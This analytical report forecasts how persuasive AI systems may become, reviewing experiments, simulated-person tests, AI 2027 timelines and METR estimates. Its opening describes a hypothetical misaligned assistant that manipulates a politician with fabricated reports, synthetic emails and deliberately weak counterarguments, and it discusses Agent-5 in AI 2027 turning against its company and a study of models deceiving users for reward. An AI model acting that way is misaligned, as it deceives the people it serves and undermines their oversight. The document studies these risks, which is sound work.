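An AI system can influence people through everything it tells them, shows them or arranges for them to hear. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to picture persuasion as a salesman in a single conversation. The essay describes a politician whose AI assistant is trying to make them distrust a longtime adviser. The assistant tells the politician directly, in its usual helpful tone, that they should distrust the adviser. That month, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent, a think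 tank publishes a critical report that an AI has fabricated, and constituents' emails, some of them synthetic, demand action on the issue the adviser had said to ignore. When the politician asks for the opposing case, the assistant gives the weakest counterarguments it can find.

Together, these messages can give the AI system a great deal of influence even if none is especially persuasive. Suppose the politician initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a suspicion about the adviser is true, and each report is twice as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. One report should raise the probability to 18%, and six independent reports should raise it to 88%. If all six come from the same AI system, they deserve little more weight than one, but a politician who can't see their common origin will treat them as six independent reports.

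The same mechanism can work through selection, since an assistant that summarises the news or sorts a politician's mail can leave things out without lying. The essay argues that people will have strong incentives to believe such a system, because it will usually be right and those who check everything will fall behind rivals who don't. It claims that AI could persuade most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as dismissing a loyal adviser, but not that it could make them believe one plus one is three.

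The essay explains how influence could grow, but it assumes the conditions that make the growth possible. Its AI system gives better advice than any human, has the goal of deceiving people, and reaches the politician's staff, voters and reading material at the same time. The essay cites the Pentagon's adoption of AI and politicians' use of chatbots as signs that these conditions are approaching. Those examples show that officials use AI, but not that they would dismiss someone on a chatbot's advice. Buyers could also prevent much of the coordination by using competing systems that don't share a memory, as the essay recommends.

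A reader's reply to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* compares such AIs with human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. Politicians trust these advisers too much or too little, but democracies have survived. The reader expects AI to cause similar problems unless it becomes superintelligent at persuasion or decision-making. The comparison is convincing for an AI that advises on one subject and has human rivals, but less so for one that advises every official on every subject, because the officials would have nobody independent to ask.

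Some people would call this deference rather than persuasion. The distinction matters for forecasting because an experiment that measures how much one conversation changes a stranger's views would not capture deference. A better measure might be how often people act on an assistant's advice without checking it, recorded over several years as assistants improve.

### How large an advantage is enough?

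*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of rapid AI progress, suggests that an AI system could gain power without extraordinary persuasive ability. In the scenario, AI systems at a fictional American company called OpenBrain take over its research and then begin to work against it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they are "intentionally not claiming that superintelligent AI can convince any human of anything", and they aren't sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country. The most advanced system in the scenario, Agent-5, does ordinary lobbying and office politics instead. They write that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at these as a typical corporate lobbyist.

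A small advantage in persuasion can change the outcome when a small, closely divided group makes the decision. At the point where the scenario branches, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI system that may be working against the company. If two members had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–4 against. An AI system trying to secure such a vote would need to persuade only the few wavering members, and it could spend months learning what each of them cared about.

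Kastner, who wrote a related scenario in which an AI system helps a company's chief executive gain political power, tentatively suggests that the political skill of the best humans might be enough if the system also had information on what everyone involved wanted and knew.

Thousands of skilled lobbyists already work in national capitals and none has taken over a government, which is an objection to the claim that a modest advantage in persuasion suffices. Lobbyists compete with one another, and officials know whom they work for. If a typical lobbyist's skill is enough for Agent-5, its power must come from other advantages, which include all-day access to officials, many coordinated copies and useful advice. The claim therefore depends mostly on access and trust, so forecasters have a reason to watch how institutions use AI even if persuasion experiments show no further progress.

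### Why practice is slow

Software tests can often show within seconds whether code works, so a developer can let a model attempt millions of problems and reinforce whatever succeeds. Confirming that someone has really changed their mind takes weeks, because most of the immediate effect of persuasion fades. Import AI describes a start-up called Recursive whose automated research system set records in training small language models. The company says its results hold especially when a goal is "well-defined, measurable, and quick enough to evaluate many times", a description that fits lasting persuasion poorly.

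A rough calculation shows the cost. Suppose that a developer wants to know whether one way of arguing is 1 pp more persuasive than another, that final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that people's starting ratings account for 64% of the variance. The developer needs about 3,500 people in each group, or 7,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only the effect after a month matters, and 39% of it survives, the difference to detect shrinks to 0.39 pp. The number of people required rises with the square of that reduction:

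7,000 ÷ 0.39² ≈ 46,000.

The developer also has to wait a month for each answer, which leaves time for about 12 successive rounds a year.

A company with a popular chatbot could easily find enough people, since 46,000 is about 0.005% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. It could run hundreds of comparisons at once, but it would still have to wait a month for the results. It would also need to know what users believed before and afterwards. Some users say in the chat that the model has convinced them, but they may only be polite, or may have wanted to be convinced.

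Ratings of replies are much easier to collect, but they measure whether people liked a reply, not whether it changed their minds. *Risks from AI persuasion* advises developers against training models on naive customer feedback. A model trained that way may learn to flatter. If flattery led people to trust the model, it could make later persuasion easier, so a company might increase its product's influence without trying to.

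Some kinds of persuasion produce quick, clear results. A seller knows within minutes whether a customer has bought something, and a fraudster knows whether the victim has paid. If training on human responses produces large gains, they will probably appear in selling and fraud well before they appear in lasting political or religious conversion.

Simulated people could respond in seconds. Researchers are already trying to model how a person's beliefs change over several exchanges, as in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026). But a persuader trained on simulations could learn to exploit their quirks and then fail with real people. Simulated participants can also change how the persuader behaves, as they did with Gemini in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. A developer could train mostly on simulations and check the results on real people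 every few weeks. This would probably make learning much faster, but the developer would have to update the simulations with new human data whenever the persuader found a tactic they hadn't captured.

Learning from long relationships is the hardest kind to speed up. A system has to wait a year to see what builds trust over a year, however fast it runs.

### The dates in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the scenario's lead author, has a longer record of forecasting in this area than most. In earlier writing, he expected persuasion tools to improve gradually while defences improved too, though he thought even small gains could matter a great deal. In 2021 he published a forecast of AI developments up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) calls it remarkably accurate but lists a few misses, including a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not happened.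 One miss proves little, and this one concerned the behaviour of propagandists rather than the abilities of models. It is still a reason for caution, because someone who forecasts the technology well may not forecast how people will use it to persuade.

In *AI 2027*, persuasion becomes important only after AI has automated AI research.

| Date in the scenario | AI research | Influence on people |
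|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI surpasses the best human programmers at AI research | None described |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheaper model to the public | 10% of Americans consider an AI "a close friend" |
| August 2027 | AI surpasses the best human AI researchers | Officials worry about AI propaganda |
| November 2027 | AI is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | Agent-5 outdoes any group of humans at office politics |
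| December 2027 | AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task | Senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day |
| Mid-2028 | AI runs OpenBrain's research almost unsupervised | The public gets access, and many sceptics soften after long conversations |

*AI 2027* avoids the feedback problem by assuming that social skill follows from general intelligence. In the scenario, Agent-5 can quickly teach itself to exceed top human experts in fields where it has had no special training, using easily available material rather than practising persuasion on thousands of volunteers. It also reads the company's emails and internal messages.

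The most important disagreement about far-superhuman persuasion is probably whether that assumption is right. GPT-4o offers some support for it, because the model became much more persuasive through changes that OpenAI presumably made for other reasons. But it improved largely by supplying more claims, which is closer to research than to politics. Knowing when to flatter a senator or how to calm a frightened committee may depend on experience that nobody has written down. A system with access to private messages could learn some of this from past disputes, but it would still have to learn how people respond to an AI.

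The forecasters have changed their dates several times. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. The group's August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

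Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported a larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed AI development by much. Kokotajlo had until then given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. The group defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI ones.

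Their main evidence was an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the real world five months ahead of their scenario.

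The estimate is less firm than that comparison suggests. METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard the test questions were assumed to be, and at 1.1 AI would have sped up progress by only 8%. METR believes computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, but it removed the evidence for this from the public report. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

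According to 凤凰网, most of the tests behind METR's estimate have clear goals and results that anyone can check, so they measure progress in areas where feedback is quick. A forecaster could therefore accept the new dates for automated research and still doubt that far-superhuman persuasion would follow within months.

### If automated AI research comes later

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 masters politics three months after AI surpasses the best human researchers. AI 2027 says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the three months would become 15, moving the date from November 2027 to November 2028. If AI surpasses human researchers only at the end of 2032, the dates become March 2033 and March 2034. On this reasoning, each year's delay in automating AI research delays superhuman political skill by about a year.

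The delay could also be longer than either figure, because automated research speeds up only part of the process. Even if a thousand AI researchers could design a better persuader in a week, they would still have to wait a month to learn whether the opinions it changed last that long. Officials would also need time to trust a new adviser. In the scenario, most senior government officials come to trust Agent-5 as an adviser within a few months. If they took two years instead, superhuman advice would have little political effect before 2030.

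If AI doesn't automate its own research before 2035, persuasive ability will have to improve through larger models, better post-training and practice on human users. These could add several points to a conversation's effect, but no known trend among them leads to persuasion far above the human level. That would require a discovery, and nobody can predict when it would come.

The growth of total influence depends much less on automated research. Even if assistants were no more intelligent than those of 2026, people could come to rely on them for news, advice and company, and the assistants could keep longer memories and handle more of their users' correspondence. How far this goes by 2035 will depend largely on what companies sell and what people are willing to delegate.

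## How wide is the uncertainty, and what drives it?

Two people who agree almost completely about how persuasive AI is can still give estimates as far apart as 8% and 61% for the chance that it will be practically useful to manipulators by the end of 2028. Disagreement about whether operators can reach enough people and whether the persuasion will last is enough to produce that gap. More laboratory experiments would do little to settle that disagreement.

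The choice of threshold makes an even larger difference. The table lists six sources of uncertainty, roughly in order of importance. Where possible, it expresses each in years, assuming growth of about 1.1 points a year, the rate implied by the trend in computing power.

| Source of uncertainty | How far it can move the answer |
|---|---|
| Threshold chosen | AI reached lay parity in text by late 2024, but far-superhuman persuasion may not arrive by 2035 |
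| Transfer from experiment to practice | The average shift is 50 times as large if half of a population talks to the AI as it is if 1% does |
| Growth rate | Gaining 5 points takes about 4 years or about 22, depending on which models set the slope |
| Elicitation | The best combination of methods tested moved people 6.5 points more than the average one, or about six years of growth |
| Adaptation by targets and platforms | Largely unmeasured outside experiments |
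| Measurement error | Estimates can easily differ by a point between similar experiments, or about one year of growth |

Forecasters can remove the first source of uncertainty by stating which threshold they mean. The most important remaining source depends on that threshold. It is transfer for practical usefulness, while for far-superhuman persuasion it is the growth rate. Automated AI research could change that rate enough to make the existing trend irrelevant.

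Measurement error comes last only because researchers have measured open argument fairly well. Results for manipulation can depend on the task, however. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading models in several environments and found no stable propensity to manipulate. When a model could gain by misrepresenting its future actions, deception depended mainly on the size of the reward and how permissive the user was. When it had to distort facts, the difficulty of the manipulation mattered most. A company that tests only one kind of task could report that its new model manipulates less, even if another task would show the opposite.

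### What ethical experiments leave out

A test under-elicits an ability when the model could do better with different instructions, more training or fewer restrictions. Linch reports that researchers find it hard to bring out AI's full persuasive ability, for practical and ethical reasons. He also thinks we understand this ability much less well than AI's ability in cybersecurity or mathematics. A cybersecurity tester can let a model attack a copy of a company's network and see whether it gets in, but persuasion researchers have no equivalent copy of a person to test on.

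The practical limits mostly concern effort. In the 2026 expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the coached debaters about 16 hours of paid preparation. The AI systems were general-purpose models using a single strategy from the 2025 experiments. A determined operator would try many strategies on real targets and keep whatever worked.

Ethical limits on experiments rule out much of what a manipulator would do. Researchers usually tell models to stick to facts or at least not to deceive. They use small bonuses and invented investments, and may exclude people whose health makes them vulnerable. The covert Reddit test broke some of these limits, but its design was too weak to show how much the false identities helped.

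Permission to lie might increase a model's persuasiveness less than one would expect when the subject is public policy. Participants in the expert study were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so inventing claims may add little when a model can already make plenty of true ones. Lying should help much more when the facts are against the operator. A fraudster selling a worthless investment has no good evidence to offer, and we can learn little about that case from the policy experiments.

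Studies that leave out vulnerable people can also miss an AI's ability to influence them, even if the average barely changes. Suppose an AI could move 2% of people by 60 points and everyone else by 10. The average would be 0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 10 = 11 points, and a study that excluded the vulnerable 2% would report 10. A campaign could rely on that figure, but it would greatly understate the AI's effect on the people a fraudster would look for.

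The published results understate what an unscrupulous operator could achieve with someone who is listening, because the studies didn't draw out the models' full capabilities. They also overstate the effect on a whole population, because the participants were paid to listen. We can't assume that these errors cancel out, since their sizes are unknown and depend on the operator.

### Results arrive late

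Linch notes that before the expert study appeared in June 2026, published research covered only models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the delay for five studies that tested AI on real people. The last, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, used GPT-5 as the persuader.

| Study | Model tested | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with paid human persuaders | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | May 2025 | 7 months |
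| British policy conversations | GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | July 2025 as a preprint, December 2025 in *Science* | 4 months, then 9 |
| DeepMind manipulation study | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | March 2026 | 4 months |
| Expert study | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Belief tracing | GPT-5 (August 2025) | June 2026 | 10 months |

The delay is longer for the expert study's best-known result. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, so most of the conversations must have taken place around November 2025. The study therefore mostly compared the debaters with models older than Claude Opus 4.6. One model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, was about ten months old when the results came out.

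Experiments tied to an election can take longer still. The American voter experiment appeared more than a year after the vote.

If persuasiveness rises by 1.1 points a year, a gain of about 0.4 points would go unseen during a four-month delay, and about 0.9 points during a ten-month delay. Neither gain would change a forecast much, but a jump like the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o could also happen entirely within the delay.

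Developers can avoid most of the delay by testing a model before they release it, as DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Pro. Outside researchers rarely get access that early.

### Testing on simulated people

Simulated people would solve both problems if they behaved like real ones. A researcher can tell one language model to play someone with a given opinion and have another try to persuade it. The persuader can lie without hurting anyone, and the researcher doesn't have to recruit participants.

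Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested ten models and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* on 15 February 2026, seven weeks after the date of the newest model. In one test, a model tried to reverse another model's attitude on a controversial topic, and succeeded in 82.2% to 98.8% of conversations, depending on the persuader. In another, it tried to steer the other model's vote, and succeeded in 65.3% to 94.4%.

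These success rates are very weak evidence of how well the models would persuade people. In the attitude test, moving the target even one step in the intended direction on a ten-point scale counted as success. The persuader always argued against the target's starting position, so a target that drifted towards the middle also counted as persuaded. Once several models score above 95%, the test can hardly show whether a new model is better.

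The models playing the targets were also unusually easy to persuade. Liu and colleagues in Shanghai attribute this to a "compliance-obedience bias" caused by training that rewards models for pleasing users. When they used records of real people's behaviour to train two target models to resist, the average shift fell by 62% in the smaller model and 49% in the larger. The score therefore depends on the target model as well as the persuader.

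An earlier round of the laboratory's tests included real people as well as simulated targets. Claude Sonnet 4 moved 63.1% of people and 93.7% of simulated targets in the intended direction. For GPT-4o, the figures were 43.5% and 89.5%, while for OpenAI's o4-mini they were almost equal, at 54.3% and 54.7%. Because the gap varies by model, no single correction could turn the simulated results into human ones. Of the nine persuaders tested on both, GPT-4o ranked second with simulated targets and second from last with people.

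The two tests in the 2026 report also gave conflicting results. ByteDance's Doubao model had the lowest success rate at changing attitudes and the highest at changing votes. Either test alone would give the wrong idea about which model to worry about.

### How closely models imitate people

A fairer question is whether a model can imitate a particular person. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 391 British adults, who rated their agreement with statements on three subjects, such as universal basic income and weight-loss drugs, then read three Reddit comments on each subject and rated the statements again. The researchers then gave six language models each participant's demographic details, personality scores and starting opinion, along with the same comments, and had them play that participant.

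Five of the six models showed no significant bias on average, but their predictions for individuals were off by between 0.64 and 0.82 steps on a five-point scale. GPT-5-Mini had an average bias of only 0.01 steps but a typical individual error of 0.82, because its predictions were too high for some people and too low for others. Errors on different subjects also cancelled out in the totals, so a simulation that looks accurate overall may be wrong about the subject an operator cares about.

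The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones did, but by smaller amounts. Producing too few large shifts is a serious flaw in a test of manipulation, because the few people whose opinions change a lot can matter most. The simulations also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Pohl and colleagues found that the models failed altogether when they had to infer people's starting opinions, and that demographic and personality details didn't consistently help. A researcher would therefore have to survey real people first, so simulation would save less time.

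Models and people also differ in what persuades them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) measured how far they agree about what is persuasive, using Cohen's kappa, a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.079 and 0.178. If chance agreement were 50%, these scores would mean that models and people agreed in 54% to 59% of cases. Compared with people, the models gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility and formatting. A test that uses models to simulate people would therefore probably underestimate emotional manipulation in particular.

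### A model that keeps track of beliefs

In the belief-tracing study, researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington tried to build a better simulated person. They first had people report how much they agreed with a statement after every message from GPT-5, instead of only before and after the conversation. About half hardly changed their answers, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then went partway back.

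Their simulation represents a person as a network of related beliefs. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans supports the belief that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each incoming message into separate arguments and estimates which beliefs each one relates to. The program then slightly raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs, and the change spreads through the network. Finally, the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

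An AI judge rated transcripts from 0 to 100 for how human they seemed. The simulation scored 81.3, real people scored 80.0, and two simpler simulations scored about 64. A program that only repeated that the statement was true or false often persuaded the simpler simulations. In one case, it raised a simpler simulation's agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet from 3% to 92%. The new simulation changed its views less in response to the repeating program than to GPT-5, as one would expect of a person.

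The new simulation's advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers compared its predictions with people's actual final beliefs. Starting from matched beliefs, it had an average error of 0.1429 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1450 and 0.1454 for the simpler simulations. Predicting from the final beliefs of another person who had started with similar beliefs gave an error of 0.1507. The new simulation therefore predicted someone's final beliefs about as well as another person's beliefs did, but so did the simulations that were swayed by bare assertion. The check covered only one statement and 76 people, and *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* describes the result as a "pilot signal".

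The choice of simulation also changed which persuader looked best. The repeating program ranked first or second of six with the simpler simulations, ahead of most of the leading models, but last with the new simulation. Simulated people can help researchers choose which strategies to try on real participants, but so far they can't show that a model has passed a threshold.

### Whether people learn to resist

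People may learn to resist AI persuasion, but forecasts usually assume they will respond in 2028 as they did when researchers tested them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a short exercise in which participants play the part of a language model in training. People who did the exercise had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by AI across three scenarios. If half of the people who didn't do the exercise were persuaded, about 37% of those who did it would be.

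The exercise doesn't seem to have made people suspicious of everything, because those who were still persuaded to give to charity gave more. This result is in tension with the *International AI Safety Report*, in which Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that education helps. They cite research in which people who knew about AI or often used it were deceived as easily as others. Practice may help where knowledge alone does not, but one experiment can't establish that, and operators would presumably adapt their methods.

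For a political campaign, resistance of this size matters less than reach. A fall from 50% to 37% reduces the number of people persuaded by about a quarter, while a platform that blocks half of the campaign's conversations reduces it by half. Platforms can also act much faster than a population can learn to resist.

### Multiplying the conditions

A rough calculation shows how much each disagreement matters. Suppose practical usefulness by the end of 2028 requires an AI system to have a sufficient effect in the laboratory, adequate reach and a lasting effect. The probability of practical usefulness is then the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given both. A sceptic might choose 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and someone more worried 0.95, 0.8 and 0.8. These inputs are assumptions rather than estimates from data.

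| Sufficient laboratory effect | Adequate reach, given the effect | Lasting effect, given both | Practical usefulness by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 58% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 61% |

Replacing the sceptic's first input with the worried person's raises the result by less than half a percentage point, while replacing the other two raises it by about 50 points. An experiment that made the laboratory effect certain would raise the sceptic's estimate only from 8% to 9%. A field trial that measured how many people respond, and whether they still hold the new view months later, could change either person's estimate a great deal.

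The two sets of inputs may also describe different operators. The low values suit a campaign that messages strangers about a policy and needs them to stay persuaded for a year, while the high values suit a company whose users already talk to its chatbot every day. Two forecasters who think they disagree about AI may therefore have different operators in mind.

The calculation also treats each condition as either met or unmet, although more of one can make up for less of another. An operator who reaches twice as many people can accept half the effect on each, and a fraudster hardly needs a lasting effect. The calculation also leaves out cost, although practical usefulness depends on it.

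The second and third inputs must be conditional probabilities, which are easy to get wrong. Suppose someone gives lasting effects a 30% chance overall. If people come to rely on AI assistants for daily advice, reach and repetition will increase, so the chance of a lasting effect given adequate reach might be 60%. The sceptic's result would then be 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 16%.

The calculation covers one operator, but the technology could become useful to any of several. If three kinds of operator each had an independent 8% chance of finding it useful, the chance that at least one would is about 22%. Their chances are probably linked, because they would use the same models and face some of the same platforms. That would make the true figure lower.

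A forecast for 2028 also has to be consistent with what the forecaster believes about the present. The earlier example about missing public signs left a 30% to 46% chance that AI persuasion is already practically useful. Someone who accepts those figures can't also give an 8% chance that it will have become useful by the end of 2028. A forecaster who multiplies several modest-looking probabilities can easily make this mistake without noticing.

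### How the *International AI Safety Report* states its confidence

Bengio and colleagues give no probability or date in their section on manipulation, but describe in words how confident they are in each claim. They are most confident that conversations with AI can measurably change beliefs, because many laboratory studies have found this. They describe the evidence on real-world effectiveness as limited, and say there is little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or works better than content written by people. They warn that tests of persuasive ability may overestimate or underestimate it.

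The report appeared in February 2026, before the expert study. It says that AI is often at least as persuasive as non-experts and can match human experts in writing static text. The expert study supports a stronger claim about AI's persuasiveness in written conversation during experiments, but doubts remain about its effects in practice. Bengio and colleagues are least certain about the future. They see several ways AI could become more manipulative but limited evidence about how large the effects will be, and say that risks could "increase sharply via training and dependence, or plateau due to real-world complications".
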